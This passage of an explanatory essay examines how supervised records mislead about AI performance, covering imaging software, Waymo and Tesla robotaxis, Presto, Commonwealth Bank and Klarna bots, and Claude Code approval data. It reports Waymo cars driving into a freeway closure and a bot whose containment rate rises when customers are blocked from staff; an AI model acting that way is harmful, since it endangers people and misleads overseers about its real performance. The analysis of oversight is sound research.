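Software can handle a large share of scans and still be poor at detecting abnormal ones. In an Indian study by Subramanian and colleagues, the software handled 99.8% of about a million X-rays but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Because so few of the X-rays were abnormal, only one in every 1,000 that the software cleared was abnormal, despite the poor detection.

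Only one of the 11 studies took place on a large scale under real working conditions. It covered 575,549 X-rays in Moscow, and the software handled 54.8% of them. Vasilev led both that study and the review. The study reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any reader, human or machine. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Their evidence supports trials in screening centres, where disease is uncommon, but not unsupervised use in hospitals.

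### When doctors make the result worse

Supervision can also make software look worse than it is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Working together tended to hurt performance on decisions, such as classifying an image, and to improve it when people were creating text or pictures.

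In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with a chatbot and some without. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it left much of what it could contribute out of their final answers. However, the cases were tidy summaries, and a chatbot that does well on those may do worse when it has to gather the facts from a patient.

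A short calculation shows when review helps. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct results that the reviewer spoils. The error rate with review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

so review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s. Take a reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils 5% of correct results. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, review brings the error rate down to 10% + 4% = 14%. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to 1% + 4.9% = 5.9%. The break-even point is an error rate of about 9%. An organisation that judged the better system by its supervised record would think it made three times as many mistakes as it does.

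In practice c and s change too. A good system's remaining errors may be the hardest to spot, which lowers c. A reviewer who has learned to trust the system will also interfere less, which lowers s. The number of readers matters as well. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated readers who lean towards the AI's answer. This bias improved results for single readers but worsened them for screening systems with several readers, presumably because a second opinion adds less when both readers follow the same software.

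People still add a great deal when they are better than the software, or at least better on the cases that are hard for it. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, cite a German study of more than a million mammograms in which the AI alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists. When the AI handled only the scans it classified with high confidence and radiologists read the rest, the combination outperformed unaided radiologists.

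The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the software beat the average radiologist overall, but four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but to rule out a real difference before letting the software read scans alone, a hospital would need to compare which cancers the software and radiologists miss, as well as how many.

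## Driverless cars: removing the safety driver

When a test driver grabs the wheel, no one can check later whether the car would have crashed, whereas a missed tumour can still be found. The log records only that a person took over. Companies have tested self-driving cars with safety drivers for years, and some have since removed them, so we can compare the cars' supervised and unsupervised records.

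### California's count of takeovers

California long required companies testing self-driving cars to file disengagement reports, which state how far the cars drove and how often someone switched off the automated mode. The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026).

Miles per disengagement, the miles driven divided by the number of takeovers, depends on the safety driver as well as the software. Consumer Watchdog, a group campaigning against Uber's robotaxi plans, pointed out that the figure for Uber's partner Nuro fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, but that drop alone doesn't show that the software got worse.

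Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. A nervous driver catches 95% of these errors and also takes over nine times per 10,000 miles when nothing is wrong, so the software averages about 1,000 miles per takeover. A relaxed driver catches only 70% of the errors but takes over needlessly only once per 10,000 miles, which raises the average to about 5,900. The same software therefore appears almost six times better with the relaxed driver, who misses six times as many dangerous errors. Approval rates have the same flaw, since they rise when reviewers miss more.

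The choice of roads also affects the score. Suppose the software needs a takeover every 5,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 500 miles downtown. A company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs would report about 2,600 miles per takeover. If it split its driving evenly between the two, it would report about 900. Nuro's score fell by a similar proportion, and readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether its software got worse or it drove on harder streets.

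California has now dropped the requirement. The old rule covered even precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software driving reliably. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled as data companies must report.

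This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some evidence. Software that is working properly can still misjudge a cyclist's speed. If the DMV doesn't count that as a malfunction, a takeover that prevented a serious crash could go unreported.

### Simulating the next few seconds

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tries to work out what each takeover prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and applies it to 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. It also includes 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to September 2020. The cars kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and did not drive in heavy rain or dust storms.

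For each takeover, Waymo loads the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data into a simulator and lets the software carry on driving for a few seconds. Waymo uses the software version that was running in the car at the time. Testing the latest version would be misleading, because engineers have used these same takeovers to improve it. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.

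An overlap in the simulation doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because the other person was reacting to what the operator did. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross and accelerates again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it, though a real driver would probably have slowed too.

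Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. The model includes a reaction time and physical limits on braking and steering. If the two vehicles still collide, Waymo estimates the likely injuries from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
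| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated cases were real contacts that would have been worse without the operator. The other 27 were contacts that occurred only in simulation. Excluding the one crash in driverless mode, the cars had 19 contacts with operators aboard (3.1 per million miles) and would have had 46 without them (7.5 per million miles). The supervised record therefore omits more than half of the contacts that would have occurred without operators.

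The record of actual contacts also gave the wrong impression of what kind of crash to expect. In most of them, another driver ran into the back of a stationary car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Operators are much better at avoiding a vehicle that pulls out of a side road, so anyone looking only at the actual contacts would have concluded that crossing traffic was hardly a problem.

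Schwall and colleagues also report that in more than 99.9% of takeovers, simulations showed no contact would have occurred without the takeover. If that share applies to these miles, the 27 prevented contacts would mean drivers took over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles. That so few takeovers prevented a contact supports California's complaint about counting them.

### What the simulation assumes

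The simulations are weakest in predicting how other people behave. Waymo's published results use a model that gives one response to each situation, but real drivers vary. A driver looking at a phone would brake later than the model predicts, so some takeovers with no simulated contact may have prevented real crashes. An unusually alert driver might have avoided some of the 29 simulated contacts. In one case, a car was travelling the wrong way at night, and Waymo assumed its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. In the simulation, the Waymo stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph.

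The models are also proprietary, so there is much that outsiders can't verify. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that Waymo uses closed-course tests to check some of the models' assumptions, such as whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does. They don't think simulation or road driving is enough by itself to decide that a car is ready.

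Serious crashes are also too rare to compare over this distance. None of the 47 contacts would have been expected to cause severe injuries. But at the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles, people would have had only about 0.6 such crashes over the same 6.1 million miles. So the clean record couldn't show that the software was better than people at avoiding serious crashes, as Schwall and colleagues acknowledge.

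Even so, this is a big improvement on treating the outcomes as unknown. The bail researchers could only put bounds on what jailed defendants would have done, whereas Waymo gets a single estimate by making some assumptions about reflexes and brakes. Waymo's estimate is also easier to make because most near-crashes are over in seconds, while a customer may take days to answer an agent's email.

### 271 million miles without a driver

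Waymo can now measure how its cars perform without an operator instead of relying on simulation. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% lower. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. About half of the simulated contacts in 2019 involved crossing or turning vehicles, so the low number of these crashes without operators is reassuring.

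The percentage depends on the human benchmark, which is an estimate. Waymo starts with police reports and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) put the human rate at only 1.27 across the wider urban area between 2022 and 2024. People crash more often in dense districts, which accounts for some of the gap. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

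The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), though they had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They read the federal crash reports for driverless cars and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Across 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

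Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should. About half of the Waymos in those crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, and nearly half of the company's California miles now carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Airbag deployment in either vehicle depends much less on whether the Waymo is carrying passengers, and Waymo reports that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% lower.

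There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on these streets, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. The record includes some human help, because remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. This doesn't make the record misleading if Waymo intends to keep those staff.

### The freeway closure

We can't infer much about freeways from any of this, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them and its driverless cars didn't use them during the IIHS study. The company later opened freeways to driverless rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

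On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

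A safety driver who saw the cones would probably have steered away from them, and that would have been one more takeover among thousands. Waymo's 2020 method might not have singled out that takeover either, because the published count includes only simulated contact, and a car can drive into a closed lane without touching anything.

Three cars entering the same closure is also typical of software, because cars running the same version tend to misread a scene in the same way. A fleet's miles are therefore less independent than miles driven by many different people.

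Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, but the DMV found that the problem persisted. The state will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the number of closures handled correctly would be a better test of that than total mileage. If a car meets an active closure once every 5,000 freeway miles, 100,000 miles without an error would include only 20 closures, and the cars' true failure rate at closures could still be as high as 14%.

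Waymo continues freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). It has returned to the supervised stage on freeways, while its service on ordinary streets continues. Restoring supervision only on freeways is sensible, because the street record was never good evidence about freeway driving.

### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

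Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. Over about eight months, it reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The count is fairly reliable, since it comes from Tesla's own filings. It is much less clear how the cars compare with human drivers, partly because no federal rule requires companies to report their mileage.

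*By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) estimates that the robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. But the 14 crashes include a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary and two cases of reversing into objects at 1 or 2 mph. Many people would never report bumps like these.

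In the IIHS study, only 22% of the driverless-car crashes were serious enough that a person might have reported them. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or one every 265,000 miles, compared with one every 246,000 for the human drivers in that study. Tesla's share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in the same month the service began. If all 14 counted, Tesla's rate would be about four times the human one. The filings are therefore consistent with a Tesla crash rate anywhere from roughly equal to the human rate up to the one in Gioino's headline.

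All of this evidence describes the cars together with their monitors, and it omits the crashes that the monitors prevented. California's disengagement reports don't help, because Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year running (Goytia 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*).

### After the monitors left

Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Six months later, its AI chief claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

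*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the newsletter Motorhead (2026), a critic, has the best available tally of the federal filings. It lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so there had been between six and nine when Tesla made the claim. The claim can be true only if none of them was "notable", which isn't one of the severity grades in the federal reports. One driverless crash did put someone in hospital, but it seems to have happened in August or September.

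Motorhead's claim of a surge in driverless crashes, with nine in August and six in September, is also questionable because the fleet was growing quickly. It had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September.

| Period | Crashes | Miles (approximate) | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to 22 July | 6–9 | 380,000 | 42,000–63,000 |
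| Without monitors, 22 July to end of September | 15–18 | 1.6 million | 90,000–108,000 |

The distances come from an outside estimate, a company claim and a critic's total, so the last column is rough. Still, on these figures, driverless crashes became less frequent per mile after July.

### Why before-and-after rates mislead

The driverless miles combined had about 12 crashes per million, compared with 17.5 per million in the monitored period. The driverless rate was almost a third lower, but there were so few crashes that chance could easily explain the difference. More data wouldn't necessarily fix the comparison.

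The main reason is that companies usually remove the driver first where driving is easiest. Tesla's first unsupervised cars ran in a small area. In an invented example, the same software without a safety driver has 5 crashes per million miles on easy streets and 20 on hard ones, and a safety driver prevents half of them.

| Stage | Miles on hard streets | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
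| With a safety driver | 50% | 6.25 |
| Without one, at launch | 5% | 5.75 |
| Without one, after expansion | 50% | 12.5 |

The safety driver was preventing half the crashes, but the case mix changes when she is removed at launch, so the crash rate falls and she wrongly appears unnecessary. After the expansion the rate more than doubles, and critics may wrongly say that the software has got worse.

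Changes in reporting can mislead in the same way. NHTSA's higher reporting threshold, which took effect in June 2025, distorts comparisons between Tesla and Waymo's earlier years, when companies had to report almost any contact. It doesn't distort the comparison between Tesla's two periods, because it applies to all of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Companies can also revise their reports later. Gioino notes that Tesla revised one from July 2025, first listed as property damage only, to record that someone had gone to hospital.

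The company could measure the monitor's effect using an unsupervised holdout, as with card payments. It would choose at random which cars carry a monitor and keep the streets, hours and software the same for all cars.

### People who drive from elsewhere

A person may still be driving a Tesla robotaxi that has no monitor, because the company lets remote operators steer its cars. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over and drove the car up a kerb into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

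Motorhead counts five such crashes, three of them since the monitors started to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. By the same count, none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a person driving remotely at the time.

Blaming the software for the steering in these five crashes would be unfair, but the crashes show that it sometimes needs a remote operator to finish the drive. When the operator does so without crashing, there is no crash report to record the help, and the trip may look like a success for the software. To know how well the cars drive alone, we would need the number of remote takeovers as well as the number of crashes.

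The question matters more for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, because it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor in the front seat couldn't take over in the usual way. Commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit concerns how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards and is not a finding about crashes.

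The Cybercab had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Motorhead's tally of the federal filings, which ends in September, lists six crashes for Tesla's whole driverless fleet. If both counts are right, at least two of the Cybercab's crashes happened after that tally ended. The Cybercab's crash rate would match the fleet's earlier driverless rate if the Cybercabs had driven about 670,000 miles, and would be double that rate at half that distance.

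## Customer-service and drive-through bots: staff who take the hard cases and repair the rest

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a system that took spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Like Tesla's robotaxis, the system relied on remote workers, and the company's headline figures left them out. The details are public because Presto was a publicly traded company and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what it had told investors.

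### Presto: "non-intervention" by restaurant staff only

Presto began installing its own speech software in September 2022. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the software could not process any order without a worker. It turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order into the restaurant's system. The software also read a confirmation back to the customer.

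Presto nevertheless said in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. In January 2023 it told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. The same month, an executive complained internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

In June 2023 Presto began piloting a version that could complete some orders alone, though workers still entered about 70% of orders. That August the company still claimed to take more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* Presto disclosed how much the off-site workers did only after it learned of the investigation. It also said then that the share of orders taken without intervention averaged 85% and reached 95% only at certain restaurants.

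The off-site workers took both easy and hard orders and corrected mistakes, and restaurant staff dealt with whatever still went wrong. The non-intervention rate is a reasonable measure for a restaurant manager who wants to free her own staff, but it doesn't show how many orders the software could handle alone. It could handle none in the original version and at most 30% in the pilot.

Presto's earlier figures were no better evidence. Until September 2022, all its installed units ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto reported completion rates of 95% to 99% for those units without checking Hi Auto's data, although Presto's executives knew that people supported that system too.

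Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. By then it had launched Pure AI, a version that has no off-site workers and passes an order to restaurant staff when it can't process it, as Verdict Foodservice reported. For that version, the non-intervention rate would be a much better measure of the software's performance, though staff might still fix a wrong order at the window without logging it. The business continues as Presto Phoenix after a sale of its assets (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

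### Commonwealth Bank: 2,000 fewer calls and 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*), so staff still answer the ones it can't deal with. The bank said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*).

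Staff disagreed. *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, says calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that in August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and let the 45 staff stay. The bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

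Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 avoided calls a week was correct, it doesn't seem enough to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours. To free that much time, each avoided call would have had to take 51 minutes. If staff spend only two thirds of their paid hours on calls, each would still have had to take 34 minutes, which is very long for a call that a bot can handle. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

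The bot may have worked even though calls rose. It could have saved 2,000 calls a week while something else added 3,000. Callers it didn't help could also have rung back. The union says the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Either way, the estimate of calls avoided left out the remaining work, which team leaders and staff on overtime were doing.

### Klarna: two thirds of the chats, a quarter of the work

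Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant in early 2024. OpenAI, which supplies the model, published the first month's results in *Klarna*. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. They resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

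Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna bought its customer service from outside companies and had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average. The assistant therefore handled two thirds of the chats but did only 23% of the work. If those workers only answered chats, each chat left to them took between six and seven times as much staff time as each of the assistant's chats would have taken. The ratio is lower if some of them also answered phones or email, but the assistant was almost certainly getting the quick cases.

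The comparison with people is much less impressive when staff take the hard cases. Part of the drop from 11 minutes to two may have come from sending the assistant easier requests, and equal satisfaction shows little if the assistant resets passwords while staff handle disputes over missing refunds.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the pursuit of AI had made customer service worse (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). Klarna started a pilot in which people log in from home to answer customers, and promised that anyone could always reach a human. But Klarna had reported no drop in customer satisfaction in the first quarter of that year (CX Dive, 2025). Both could be true, because when most requests are simple, average satisfaction barely changes even if service gets much worse for the few difficult ones. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester,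 told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions.

Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the assistant's work was growing and that Klarna was hiring people for higher-end conversations it had previously outsourced, so the many headlines that called this a reversal were misleading. By November 2025, he said the assistant's work was equivalent to that of 853 full-time staff and put the savings at $60 million.

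Klarna's accounts don't show how much the assistant saved. Customer service and operations costs rose 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. Active users rose 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. But costs were already falling before the assistant launched. Fintech Takes found from Klarna's share prospectus that they fell by $47 million in 2023 and by only $37 million in 2024, the year of the launch.

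Mitchell's *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski said Klarna had "focused too much on cost" and was recruiting its keenest customers as part-time service staff. That November, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) listed Klarna among companies rehiring people. The same month, Klarna opened a separate shopping assistant, which also helps with returns and bookings, to a small group of users (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026). Starting small makes sense because the customer-service record covers a different mix of tasks.

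Klarna's human staff handled the hard cases. At first they worked for outside companies, but Klarna increasingly recruited its own. Presumably they also corrected the assistant's mistakes, but neither the assistant's share of chats nor its satisfaction score shows how often.

### Customers who give up

Companies often judge a customer-service bot by containment, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a person. If 100 people start a chat and 70 never reach a member of staff, the containment rate is 70%. But the bot may have solved the problem for only 50 of those 70, while 12 gave up and eight phoned the next day. Software that marks a chat as "resolved without a human" when the customer stops typing would count all 70 as successes.

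A company can raise its containment rate by making the bot worse. If it hides the button for reaching a person, ten more customers might give up instead of transferring. Containment would then rise to 80%, although the bot would still solve 50 problems. The eight phone calls are recorded as new cases for staff.

### Reweighting to a new case mix

Suppose the bot has an honest error rate for the cases it handled. To predict its error rate on a different mix, a firm can again weight the error rate on each type of case by that type's share:

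overall error = sum over case types of (share of that type × error on that type)

In an invented example, a shop receives 1,000 requests. Staff handle every distressed customer, such as a widow trying to close her husband's account, and most disputes.

| Type of request | All requests | Bot handled | Bot errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 700 | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Disputed | 250 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
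| Distressed customer | 50 | 0 | none observed | unknown |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 34 | 4.25% |

If the bot took over everything, its expected error rate would be

0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × e = 6.4% + 0.05 × e

where e is its error rate with distressed customers. No reweighting can supply e, because the bot has never dealt with one. The overall rate is therefore somewhere from 6.4% to 11.4%. An analyst who leaves the type out and rescales the rest gets 6.7%, which quietly assumes that the bot would do as well with the widow as with everyone else. The formula also counts a cruel reply to her the same as a wrong delivery date, so the firm should report serious errors separately.

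A bot's record also doesn't cover features added later. Klarna's assistant, for example, at first couldn't tell people why Klarna had rejected them for certain services. When it gained that ability, its earlier conversations, however many million there were, provided no evidence of how well it would explain a rejection.

The 20% error rate for disputes may also be wrong. Suppose staff read each customer's first message and took the 150 disputes that sounded angry or complicated, but the database records all 250 as "disputed". The 20% then applies only to the milder disputes. If the bot would get half of the other 150 wrong, that adds 75 errors to the 34 observed, and the overall error rate is between 10.9% and 15.9%. The earlier range of 6.4% to 11.4% assumed that the 100 disputes the bot handled were typical. Without any assumption about the 200 requests staff took, a firm can say only that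 the bot would fail in between 34 and 234 of the 1,000.

Asking staff to record why they took each case would help, but they can't always explain a hunch. A better test is to pick some disputes at random before anyone reads them, let the bot draft every reply, and have a person check each one before it goes out. The firm can then see how the bot handles angry disputes without exposing those customers to its mistakes. For distressed customers, having the bot draft a first reply that isn't sent would at least show whether it recognises the situation.

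### Keeping the routing after promotion

If staff will keep taking distressed customers, a firm can reasonably treat 4.25% as the figure that matters. Driverless-car companies similarly limit service to certain streets. But the firm can then claim only that the bot handles requests like those 800, and that claim depends on whoever sorts the requests.

In the example, experienced staff sort the requests. Suppose the firm replaces these staff with software that spots 150 of the 200 requests they used to take. The other 50 go to the bot, which gets 25 of them wrong. The bot now makes 59 errors in 850 requests, or 6.9%, even though it hasn't changed.

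To test the router, the firm has to check the requests that went to the bot. Experienced staff could read a random 200 of them without seeing the bot's replies and mark those they would have taken themselves. In this example they should find about 12. Checking only the requests sent to staff would reveal needless transfers but none of the hard requests wrongly sent to the bot. Sometimes the bot is also the router, as in Presto's Pure AI, and then its decisions to hand requests to staff need a separate test. Customers do some of the routing too. If Klarna's customers ask for a person when they are upset, making it harder to ask will also change which cases the assistant gets.

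Routing cases to people also requires enough people to handle them. The Commonwealth Bank planned to cut the staff who answer the calls its bot passes on. Leggett says Klarna lost experienced service workers who knew the business. But Siemiatkowski maintains that nobody at Klarna lost their job, and that the company just outsourced less and didn't replace people who left.

A manager looking for savings may also underrate the remaining staff. If staff get 10% of the 200 hard requests wrong, their error rate is more than twice the bot's 4.25%, but the bot might do far worse on the same requests.

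### Counting the work that staff absorb

Repeat contacts are the easiest place to start. The firm links every chat, call and email from the same customer about the same problem within, say, 30 days, and attributes the repeat to whoever handled the first contact. In the containment example, this would catch the eight people who phoned but miss the 12 who gave up. To find them, the firm also needs to contact a random sample of "contained" customers or check whether their refunds arrived.

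Klarna published a figure on repeat inquiries, which is more informative than the share of chats its assistant handles. But the meaning of the 25% drop depends on what Klarna compared. If repeat inquiries fell across all customer service, the assistant probably helped. If the assistant's chats led to fewer repeats than chats handled by people, the difference could be due to the assistant's easier cases.

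A firm can tell whether a bot has removed work or only moved it by measuring staff minutes per case. The total should include supervisors, overtime and contractors, which would have exposed Presto's off-site workers immediately. Suppose that before the bot, 700 simple requests took four minutes each and 300 hard ones took 24, for a total of 10,000 minutes. The bot then takes all the simple requests, but staff spend 1,000 minutes repairing its mistakes. Staff still work 8,200 minutes, so a bot that contains 70% of requests has saved 18% of their time. The firm should divide the minutes by the number of customer problems, not the number of contacts. Otherwise, each repeat call counts as another case and makes the average look better.

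Jarmak advises linking each reversal to the action that caused it. If an employee corrects a bot's refund by bank transfer, the transfer should carry the refund's reference number. Goodwill payments and corrected orders should also be linked to the bot's original action. Some reversals happen because customers change their minds, so someone should review a sample and record the causes. As with card disputes, the firm also has to wait for late reversals before it calculates the rate.

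## Coding agents: what a click on "approve" shows

Many coding agents ask permission as they work, so they leave a much fuller record than customer-service bots, whose work staff often repair without leaving a trace. A coding agent reads and edits a program's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, for example to test a change or install a library. When the developer approves actions by hand, a prompt appears before each risky step, and a long session can produce hundreds of these prompts.

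Each click records only that the developer let a command run, perhaps without reading it. The quality of the resulting code may not become clear until another developer reviews the code or tries to build on it.

### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on the company's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the sessions instead of reading them themselves.

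Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop checking each step but keep watching. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because users who have switched prompts off have to interrupt to stop a bad command, while users who see every prompt can refuse it. Also, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced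 users, they supplied context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off approval prompts from the start.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. According to the study, the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

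People seem to supervise agents least on the hardest tasks. For customer-built agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approval records may therefore underrepresent difficult work, as they do when staff take the hard cases themselves.

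### Two readings of a 93% acceptance rate

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One explanation is that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible. The February study argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning people give agents less latitude than the agents can handle.

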